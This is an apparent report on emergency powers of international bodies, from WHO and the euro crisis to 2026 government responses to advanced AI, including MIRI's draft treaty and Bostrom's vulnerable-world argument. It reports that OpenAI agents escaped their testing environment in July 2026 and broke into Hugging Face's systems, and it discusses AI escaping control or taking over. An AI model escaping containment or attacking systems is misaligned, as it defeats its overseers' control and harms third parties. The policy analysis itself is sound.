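The case also shows that an international body can act against the wishes of a permanent member of the Security Council. China has no veto in WHO, and the other powerful countries gained protection from the disease while giving up almost nothing. But WHO only gave advice. China would have been far less likely to tolerate WHO closing an airport or entering a Chinese hospital. SARS was also not highly contagious, so WHO's success doesn't show that the same measures would stop a faster-spreading disease.

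### The swine flu backlash

In March 2009 Mexico detected a new strain of influenza, which became known as swine flu. On 25 April WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared the first international emergency under the revised regulations. WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. By then, without public discussion, it had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness".

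WHO's advice was not binding, but its declaration was expensive for some governments. Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccines if a pandemic occurred, and the declaration directly triggered eleven of these contracts. Governments never used large quantities of the vaccine because the disease was milder than officials had feared.

WHO kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, except the chair's, to protect them from outside pressure. It published the names after the emergency ended in August 2010, and journalists found that many members had close ties to drug companies that had profited from the response. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had already held a public inquiry and criticised WHO for lack of transparency.

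WHO's review committee found no direct evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions, and thought the new definition of a pandemic matched what WHO had always intended. But the committee criticised WHO's secrecy and its handling of conflicts of interest. WHO accepted new rules on both. These changed how its leaders had to use their authority, but WHO kept the power to declare emergencies.

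### The emergency trap

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen think the SARS response helped lead to the swine flu response through what they call the *emergency trap*. Once officials have emergency powers, they face fewer obstacles to declaring the next emergency and more pressure to declare it, since people will blame them if they could have acted and didn't. Each emergency can therefore make the next declaration more likely, even if the danger is smaller.

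The trap depends on how people assign blame. Suppose officials expect ten times as much criticism for missing a real epidemic as for raising a false alarm. It is then in their interest to declare an emergency whenever they think the chance of a real epidemic is above 1 in 11. If a scandal makes them expect half as much criticism for a false alarm as for a missed epidemic, they will wait until the chance is above 1 in 3.

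WHO did not become steadily more willing to declare emergencies after swine flu. Its committee on MERS, a deadly respiratory disease found mainly in the Middle East, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 without recommending that WHO declare one. WHO was also slow to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014. The swine flu backlash may have made its leaders too cautious, though they had other reasons to hesitate, including the fear that countries would cut off trade with West Africa.

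If the danger could kill everyone, being too reluctant to declare an emergency would be worse than being too willing, and it would be reasonable to act on a chance well below 1 in 11. But the same reasoning would let officials justify almost any measure by citing a small chance of extinction. Limits on what officials can do after declaring an emergency may therefore be more useful than a very high standard for declaring one.

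Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest giving one body the power to declare an emergency and another the power to respond. WHO's director-general still holds both powers. They also recommend stating in advance which measures are off limits, and having outsiders review the response afterwards. Völkerrechtsblog's *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (2014), a reply to the two scholars, accepts that such mechanisms are essential but warns that thinking of problems as emergencies can mislead. For example, a crisis response can send doctors to an epidemic but cannot settle the lasting dispute over how to distribute resources between rich and poor countries.

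### The euro crisis

In 2010 the Greek government could no longer borrow at rates it could afford, and investors feared that other governments would default too. The EU's treaties made each country responsible for its own debts and forbade the European Central Bank (ECB) to lend directly to governments. European leaders decided to help anyway through several arrangements.

| Measure | Who decided | Legal basis | What happened later |
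|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary rescue fund, 2010 | Governments that use the euro | A company they set up under Luxembourg law | Made no new loan agreements after mid-2013 |
| Permanent rescue fund, 2012 | The same governments | A separate treaty, backed by an amendment to EU law | Still exists |
| Conditions attached to loans | The lending governments, through officials who negotiated and monitored the terms | An agreement with each borrower | Ended with each loan programme, but new loans still require strict conditions |
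| Bond purchases, announced in 2010 and 2012 | The ECB | Its mandate for monetary policy; it would buy from investors, not from governments | The first programme ended in 2012; the ECB never used the second |

Officials from the European Commission, the ECB and the IMF, who became known as the Troika, negotiated and monitored the conditions. They required Greece, Ireland and Portugal to make detailed changes to public services, wages and employment law. In 2015 Greece had to promise to agree economic legislation with its lenders before passing it. The governments signed these agreements, but they could hardly refuse when the alternative was running out of money.

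Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the Troika worked mainly for the lending governments, especially Germany's. This arrangement let governments put pressure on another country while supposedly neutral experts made the unpopular demands. It also made responsibility hard to trace. A Greek pensioner could vote against the Greek government but not against the Commission, the ECB, the IMF or the German finance minister.

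The courts did little to restrain the new system. In 2012 the Irish politician Thomas Pringle challenged the permanent rescue fund, and Ireland's Supreme Court referred questions to the Court of Justice, which had decided *Kadi* four years earlier. The Court of Justice approved the fund because it would protect the financial stability of the whole euro area. In 2015 it also upheld the ECB's second bond-buying plan. Striking down either could have set off a new financial panic, which judges had neither the expertise nor the authority to manage.

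The permanent fund and the rule of strict conditions stayed in place after the emergency, while the Troika's power over Greek legislation was less lasting. In 2019 Kreuder-Sonnen described that power as still in force, but Greece had completed its last loan programme in August 2018, and its lenders could no longer withhold payments under it.

### Rule by several governments at once

In *Politics of last resort* (2019), the political theorist Jonathan White argues that the EU's leaders turn to emergency measures because their authority is weak. They face powerful economic interests and have only loose ties to the voters they represent. An emergency gives them a temporary reason to act where a stronger government might pass a law in the normal way.

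In White's account, ministers, central bankers and officials produce emergency rule together in informal meetings, whereas in the traditional picture a single ruler suspends the constitution. As a result, no one person clearly holds the power or can hand it back. These decision-makers also describe disputed choices as technical necessities. Hogan's *Confronting emergency politics* similarly criticizes the claim that spending cuts during the euro crisis were inevitable. According to White, such emergencies often preserve existing policies and interests, even when the methods are new.

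Koenig-Archibugi, a contributor to the forum by Heupel and colleagues, doubts that the lending governments escaped democratic control. In a survey in early 2012, 61 percent of Germans opposed bailouts for heavily indebted EU countries and 28 percent supported them. The German government offered loans with strict conditions, probably close to the most its voters would accept. A comparison of 24 countries also found that public support for spending cuts was a good predictor of how strict a government's position would be.

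He thought the trouble was that each government answered only to its own voters, although its decisions affected everyone who used the euro. Emergency summits made this worse by turning a shared problem into a contest between national leaders, who each had to look tough at home. White and Kreuder-Sonnen reply that democracy also requires open debate and a chance to organise opposition, and that Greeks had little control over their government's policies no matter how well it listened to them.

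Both views imply that national elections won't prevent an emergency coalition from mistreating outsiders. If ten governments agree to close a dangerous industry in an eleventh country, their voters may approve because someone else will suffer the losses.

### When emergency powers did some good

A ratchet is not necessarily an abuse. Vabulas (2020), reviewing Christian Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), points out that members may keep a new power because the old rules were inadequate. WHO's members, for example, had known for years that the health regulations were out of date, and they learned from SARS one way to improve them.

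Vabulas also notes that many observers thought the ECB's sweeping powers were essential to economic stability. In July 2012 the bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. Italy's and Spain's borrowing costs fell sharply over the following months, although the ECB never bought any bonds under the plan it announced that September. The promise worked because the bank could create as many euros as it needed, so investors had good reason to believe it.

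The loan conditions are harder to defend by their results, and their benefits remain in dispute. Greece's economy shrank by about a quarter during the crisis. Some of that decline would have happened without the Troika, and an immediate default might have been even more painful, but the lenders repeatedly underestimated the damage.

International bodies may also do too little. Vabulas quotes Kreuder-Sonnen's conclusion that the growing problem is a lack of authority, not an excess, and calls for research into crises in which these bodies failed to act. Kreuder-Sonnen chose bodies that had taken emergency powers, so his cases can't show how often a crisis leads a body to take them. He acknowledges this, and also that the cases can't establish when a body will keep those powers after the crisis.

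Vabulas is somewhat reassured that powerful states keep control, because this makes a runaway international bureaucracy less likely. That is true, but weaker countries may have as much to fear from the powerful states as from the bureaucracy.

### Which safeguards worked

Courts gave the strongest protection when they were independent of the body that had taken the power and could judge it after the panic had passed. The Court of Justice met both conditions in *Kadi*. In the euro cases, it reviewed its own union's response during or soon after the crisis, and it deferred to the institutions in charge. For this reason, Markus Patberg, another contributor to the forum, doubts that a written emergency constitution alone would restrain the EU. He also thinks such rules suit short measures like curfews better than the creation of lasting institutions, which was the EU's main response to the crisis.

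A national court can protect its citizens much more effectively if their country doesn't need an emergency loan. Germany was the largest lender, and in September 2012, in the middle of the crisis, its constitutional court allowed it to join the permanent rescue fund only if its liability could not exceed 190 billion euros without its representative's consent. The court also insisted that the German parliament keep control over such decisions. Portugal's constitutional court struck down some of its government's spending cuts in 2013, but the government still had to meet its lenders' targets, so it looked for savings elsewhere.

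Reviews after the event improved WHO's procedures, partly because the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which WHO did not control, had publicly criticized it. The reviews recovered none of the money governments had spent on unused vaccines. A review can help a body respond better next time, but it is of little use if a mistake during the first emergency is fatal.

Emergency powers have not always ended when their time limits ran out. WHO's emergency recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. WHO ended its swine flu emergency within sixteen months, but the one it declared over polio in 2014 was still in force more than ten years later. The Security Council created its Resolution 1540 committee for two years and has kept renewing it, most recently until 2032. Europe's temporary rescue fund stopped making new loan agreements on schedule,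 but only after governments had replaced it with a permanent one.

An end date matters more when it changes who can block a decision. Resolution 1373 has no end date, so it stays in force unless the Security Council votes to repeal it, and any permanent member could veto the repeal. If it had been set to expire after two years, any permanent member could have ended it by vetoing its renewal. Countries without a veto could have stopped a renewal only if at least seven of the fifteen members opposed it or abstained. A rule that also required approval from the UN General Assembly would give them a better chance of stopping one.

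Limited mandates restrained these bodies less than their founders had hoped. The ECB was meant to handle monetary policy but became deeply involved in national budgets, and the Council was meant to address particular threats but began to make general law. Practical limits were more effective. WHO could warn travellers but could not stop them, and the Troika's influence depended on a country's need for money. An emergency body with its own inspectors, funds and means of enforcement would be more capable, but it would lack these limits.

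The most powerful members largely escaped the new constraints. Each permanent member could veto any Security Council resolution that threatened its interests, and the United States had written the counterterrorism rules to match its own laws. Germany helped set loan conditions that it never had to meet. In 2003, after Germany and France had broken the EU's budget deficit limits, finance ministers suspended the proceedings against them. China is a partial exception, because WHO acted against its wishes during SARS, but only by publishing advice. None of these bodies forced a great power to give up something it considered vital to its security.

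## Government responses to advanced AI in 2026 and the treaties drafted for it

Great powers are hard to constrain, and this is an especially serious problem with advanced AI because most of the companies building the strongest systems are American or Chinese. Researchers worry most that people could use AI to make biological weapons, and that systems smarter than humans could escape control and kill or permanently disempower everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI can outperform people at every task. Most respondents apparently thought it less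 likely, so governments face a disputed forecast, which gives sceptics a reason to free-ride.

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) built by the American company OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Governments responded over the next four months with two joint appeals, a Security Council session, two meetings between the American and Chinese presidents, and a UN summit.

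### Appeals and summits

On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal on *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable systems. They want companies to let independent experts test these systems before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

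The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 first signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The appeal is non-binding and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed it, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

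A capability threshold would resemble the 1 percent rule for asteroids, but astronomers anywhere can measure an asteroid's path, while a company may be the only one that knows what its newest system can do. The threshold would therefore be of little use without the outside testing that the appeal also requests. The signatories have not yet specified which capabilities would count.

France convened the UN Security Council on 23 September to discuss AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, both asked governments to cooperate. Amodei said badly managed AI could endanger humanity, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance,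 global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman wanted common standards for measuring AI capabilities and a fast way to report incidents. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on the subject, asked for a common definition of an AI incident.

Two leading AI companies asked for standards, which is encouraging because the makers of CFCs long resisted regulation. But such requests put little burden on the companies until somebody writes the rules. The UN Security Council imposed binding duties on every country 17 days after the September 11 attacks, but this session consisted of briefings and statements. The United States and China can each veto a resolution that would restrict their own companies.

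President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty participants on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes its terms. Developers promised to publish the known capabilities and risks of their systems, to let qualified outsiders evaluate the systems, and to build ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders, and to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both groups agreed to strengthen early warnings and to collect non-sensitive test results in a public repository.

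NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the declaration's first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan. The American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

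The French presidency announced no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the text but that voluntary promises from AI companies had failed before. Two weeks later Macron suggested requiring companies to accept the call's principles to gain access to markets. If large economies adopted this requirement, it would work like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and give Google and Meta a reason to join. By then, as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories. The number of countries had tripled, but hardly any more companies had joined.

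The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* explains that the organisers never meant to negotiate rules there. The summit ended with UN Secretary-General António Guterres calling on states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. His envoy on technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be a structure to help countries build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres wants credible, independent oversight to support it, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December.

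Gill also said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six. Even a broad agreement could be weak, because a government without such a team could promise to report incidents but fail to notice them.

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said the country led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that it should help countries share good practices and build their own expertise. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also wanted governments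 to give equal weight to development and security.

China therefore sounds more favourable to international rules, but it might also refuse the inspections that would make them effective. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training methods. They think the United States has no incentive to accept international limits when it can regulate its own companies if it chooses.

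The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. Trump hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, and the next day the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI. Before the meeting, officials had discussed notifying each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

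Like the 1963 hotline, the channel could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict. For example, if an escaped American AI system attacked a Chinese power station, the United States could explain that it had not ordered the attack. China would still have to decide whether to believe this, and the channel would not require either country to prevent such escapes.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation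 on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Governments can reach an unwritten understanding quickly, but either side can later give a different account of what was agreed. The two governments have not said publicly what counts as a major military action, or how either could check that a person made the decision. Even if both keep the promise, it limits only how militaries use AI and does not stop companies from training more dangerous systems.

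Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its controls on advanced AI chips to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The two governments are therefore discussing common dangers while each tries to outpace the other. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

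### How the year's agreements fare against the three tests

| Step in 2026 | United States | China | What participants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian-Finnish appeal, September | Not a first signatory | Not a first signatory | A call for testing, incident reports and a possible new institution |
| US-China channel, September | Took part | Took part | Communication about AI incidents |
| Paris Call, November | Attended but did not sign | Did not sign | Voluntary testing, disclosure and shutdown mechanisms |
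| Shenzhen meeting, November | Took part | Took part | Human involvement in military decisions, unwritten |
| Bridgetown summit, November | Planned to send a diplomat | Planned to send experts | A call to begin discussions |

Governments have met quickly but have been slower to commit themselves. Four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, they had declarations, a communication channel and plans for more talks, whereas five months after the Chernobyl explosion they had two binding conventions ready to sign.

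Nobody knows whether this is too slow, because nobody knows how much notice governments will have. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate AI research, which might then produce systems far beyond human ability within months or a few years. Those forecasts date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced rapidly since. If talks that began in September 2026 took about three and a half years, as the Pandemic Agreement did to reach adoption, they would finish in early 2030, within the range of those forecasts.

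Neither of the two most important countries has joined the arrangements that require the most of developers, and the arrangements that include both require little. None of these arrangements requires anyone to stop training a system. The Paris Call could still change how companies behave if it leads them to allow evaluations they would otherwise have refused. But OpenAI and Anthropic may already have wanted to do much of what they promised, in which case their signatures changed little.

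### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies dangers from advanced AI. Their draft treaty aims to stop anyone from developing *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely. They think this could take decades, because nobody knows how to make it reliably share human goals. Developers set an AI's behaviour through automated training rather than by writing each instruction, so they often cannot tell why it made a particular choice or predict how it will act in new situations.

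The treaty would limit the computation developers use to train a system. AI researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Total computation for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would be strict enough that the developer of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, could not lawfully train the model again, since training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing systems.

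A fixed limit would become less effective as training methods improved. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a training run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, more than twice the computation used for DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or helps people evade the checks. This ban would be much harder to enforce than the limit, because a researcher can test an idea on a few computers and keep the results secret. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

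Chips are easier to find, because frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised ones and only a few companies make them. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and informants, and states would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing systems or training new ones. Engineers would later try to build tamper-resistant controls into the chips so that fewer inspections were needed.

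Assuming an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would need roughly four years to reach the banned level of training. A state that hid 25 such groups, or 400 chips worth only $12.5 million, and linked them efficiently could reach it in about two months. But a training run a hundred times larger would take those same chips about 16 years. Inspectors might therefore miss small violations and still have a good chance of catching an attempt to build something far beyond present systems, unless someone discovers a way to do it with much less computation.

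The limit is partly a guess, since nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous. In Barrett's games, players who didn't know the threshold for catastrophe stopped cooperating. A legal limit gives governments a definite line to coordinate on, but they have less reason to respect it than they would a known threshold. A government may still be tempted to cross the line if it expects nothing terrible to happen just above it.

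The United States and China would lead the coalition and would initially be the only members of its executive council, because Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties can block changes. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up, so the treaty eventually has to cover the whole world.

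The coalition would first offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If they still refused to join, members would stop them from buying AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and could add economic sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project to build superintelligence. Disruption is a more plausible penalty than breaking the ban in return, but attacking a nuclear-armed holdout could start a war. The plan also places few outside constraints on the two leading powers, much as the permanent members of the Security Council faced few after 2001.

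Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful technology, give up America's lead, hurt markets, expose some secrets and create some risk of authoritarian rule. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the danger of continuing the race. Many of the political obstacles resemble those of 1946. The leading country would have to surrender an advantage, and its rival would have to admit inspectors to facilities it considers vital. MIRI's plan at least allows the two countries to build up to the full treaty in stages, and each could verify compliance independently rather than trust a new world authority.

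### When the restrictions would end

A government might accept a pause more readily if it knew what would end it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July workshop, Finke (2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose; they mostly cover withdrawal by individual members before then. Some such treaties have had expiry dates, but these apply whether or not the danger has passed.

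An AI treaty needs better exit terms because its members would be giving up a technology they expect to be very valuable. Finke proposes gradually raising the amount of training that developers may do, with each increase allowed only after members have met a condition. A good condition would track the real danger and be easy to verify, but these aims conflict. Everyone can tell when a date has passed, while experts may disagree for years about whether an AI system is safe. Companies that want to resume work would try to meet the wording of a condition without reducing the risk, and opponents of AI might try to keep the restrictions after it had become safe.

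A fixed term is simple, but developers who expect the treaty to lapse could spend its last year preparing much larger training runs, and lobbyists would know when to put pressure on governments. A council of experts could instead estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years with and without the restrictions. Governments might still reject its answer because they weighed unemployment or military dangers differently.

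Finke recommends combining the two. States would agree on a fixed period and found an organisation that would use the time to set conditions for relaxing the limits. Governments would be postponing one of the hardest parts of the negotiation, as they did with the Pandemic Agreement. That agreement has not taken effect because its annex is missing, whereas the AI treaty would restrict training from the start. The organisation would need outside supervision, because its officials would decide when their own work was finished and could keep the restrictions longer than necessary.

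Members could also leave in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, which took about four months. If an outsider began building one large enough to catch up, members would have time to respond before it was ready. The clause protects members and may persuade them to sign, but a determined government could also use it to escape a supposedly long pause within four months. Better tracking of chips would reveal an outsider's plans sooner and allow a longer notice period.

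### Preparing for a crisis or acting before one

Many people doubt that governments can agree on anything like this now. Wilkinson and colleagues argued this for Chatham House, a British research institute, in March 2026, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face. In their view, the United States and China want to win the AI race, smaller powers fear losing access to AI, and international bodies lack technical skill and enforcement power. They argue that no summit or statement of principles can remove these conflicts of interest, so rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis has made inaction too damaging.

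They don't want a crisis, and they warn that crises often produce bad rules, so they advise governments to prepare good rules in advance. Governments should draft treaties in separate parts that they can adopt quickly, and agree beforehand on which risks are unacceptable. National institutes that test AI should have a formal role in an emergency, with money, set triggers for action and democratic supervision. Officials also need private lines to their foreign counterparts, better information from companies and practised methods for shutting down or repairing a dangerous system.

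After the attack on Hugging Face, its co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council that the company had defended itself partly with a Chinese AI model, because comparable American tools had more restrictions. An emergency plan could specify in advance who may use less restricted tools for defence, and for how long, so that a company under attack doesn't have to search for a tool that works.

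Wilkinson and colleagues cite Chernobyl, the 2008 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattacks as shocks that produced new rules or institutions. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has already discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which governments set up after the 2008 crisis. But people remember most of these shocks because new rules or institutions followed. The break-in of July 2026 fits the theory only partly. It soon drew leaders' attention, but it has not given the great powers compatible interests, one of the conditions that helped after Chernobyl.

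Waiting for a larger shock could be fatal. Scher and colleagues think the hardest safety problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They add that delay will make a treaty harder to verify, because chips will spread, more companies may learn to make them, and AI may begin to improve itself rapidly. By the time governments get an unmistakable warning, they could have lost the best means of enforcement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, made a similar argument to VOA about military AI. He expects deadly mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forces a change, and wants governments to work out now how such errors could start or worsen a war.

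Governments can prepare for a crisis while seeking agreement now, and doing both may be better than waiting. Suppose the next major AI accident has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, but would raise the chance of a treaty from 10 to 50 percent if people survived it. Governments that wait have a 40 percent chance of getting a treaty and a 20 percent chance of extinction. If they try first, with a 10 percent chance of success, and a treaty would prevent the accident, their overall chance of getting one rises to 46 percent and the chance of extinction falls to 18 percent. This assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, but a weak agreement that reassured the public could lower the later chance of a strong one, as the 1963 ban on visible nuclear tests may have done.

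Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a global treaty is the wrong priority. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says negotiations would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws on AI and computer hacking, hold developers liable, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. This could begin without China's consent and would reach many of the leading developers, who are based in the United States or sell in Europe. It might make them far more careful about tests like the one that went wrong in July. But existing laws mostly punish harm or careless conduct, so a company could obey them and still build the system that MIRI's treaty would ban.

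## Arguments for and against strong central authority in an existential emergency

Laws that punish harm after the event don't help if the first accident kills everyone. To prevent such an accident, governments might have to watch people far more closely and compel other states to do the same. Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case for building that capacity, and he admits it could go very badly wrong.

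### The vulnerable-world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put it back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck. Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, anyone could have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass.

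His first premise is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, so the premise covers disasters well short of extinction. He regards the premise as an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The long run of harmless inventions can't settle the matter, since it would look the same whether the next invention was harmless or devastating. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way.

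The second premise is that present institutions couldn't cope. Police can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a crime, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. If one person in a million would do this, that is about 8,000 people.

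The third premise is that milder remedies wouldn't be enough. Stopping all research would itself be a catastrophe. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because some technologies would let a single person cause the destruction. That leaves policing thorough enough to stop nearly every attempt, and a global authority able to make every state comply. Bostrom imagines a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers decide whether to intervene.

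Some dangers would require global governance but not intensive policing. One example is a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, since surveillance of ordinary citizens would do little about it. A cheap recipe for a deadly virus would require both, because policing would be needed everywhere, along with some way of dealing with a state that refuses to do it.

Bostrom considers it unwise to rely on ad hoc cooperation instead of preparing early. He thinks the time between a danger becoming obvious and the last moment to stop it could be days or hours, or that there might be none if leaders couldn't explain the danger without spreading it. Governments could build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but this would expose people to some risk of abuse from the day the system was ready, even if no emergency ever came.

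### A single highest authority

The most complete form of central control is a *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a powerful AI, or even a moral code that people everywhere followed and enforced.

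Any singleton could solve global coordination problems. In the earlier example of ten states facing a shared disaster, a single authority would spend 50 billion dollars to avoid a loss of 200 billion, whether or not the states trusted one another or knew the exact threshold.

An emergency authority need not be a singleton. A body that inspects laboratories, and that its members can dissolve, falls far short of one. However, designers can't easily give an authority the power to overcome any holdout without also enabling it to overcome anyone who later tries to close it down.

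This creates a danger of *lock-in*, where a state of affairs, good or bad, can no longer be changed. A permanent end to nuclear war would be a good lock-in. But Bostrom points out that people can leave a badly governed state today, rivals can overtake it, and better-run countries can show its reformers what is possible. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. He still thinks humanity will probably form a singleton eventually.

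### World totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan regards world government as the main political route to lasting tyranny. In *The totalitarian threat*, he writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, though they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. They mostly wanted to turn ordinary people into willing servants, so a world dictatorship with no enemies left might be just as cruel.

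Past totalitarian regimes didn't last long. Hitler's fell in under thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks a regime's survival depends on finding successors who still believe in it. In extracts published on Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian state with freer rivals has to expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously behind, and that those influences weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shut those influences out.

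Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. When he quoted this estimate on Econlib (2008), he warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the reason for a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". He admitted that the figure involved guesswork and that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

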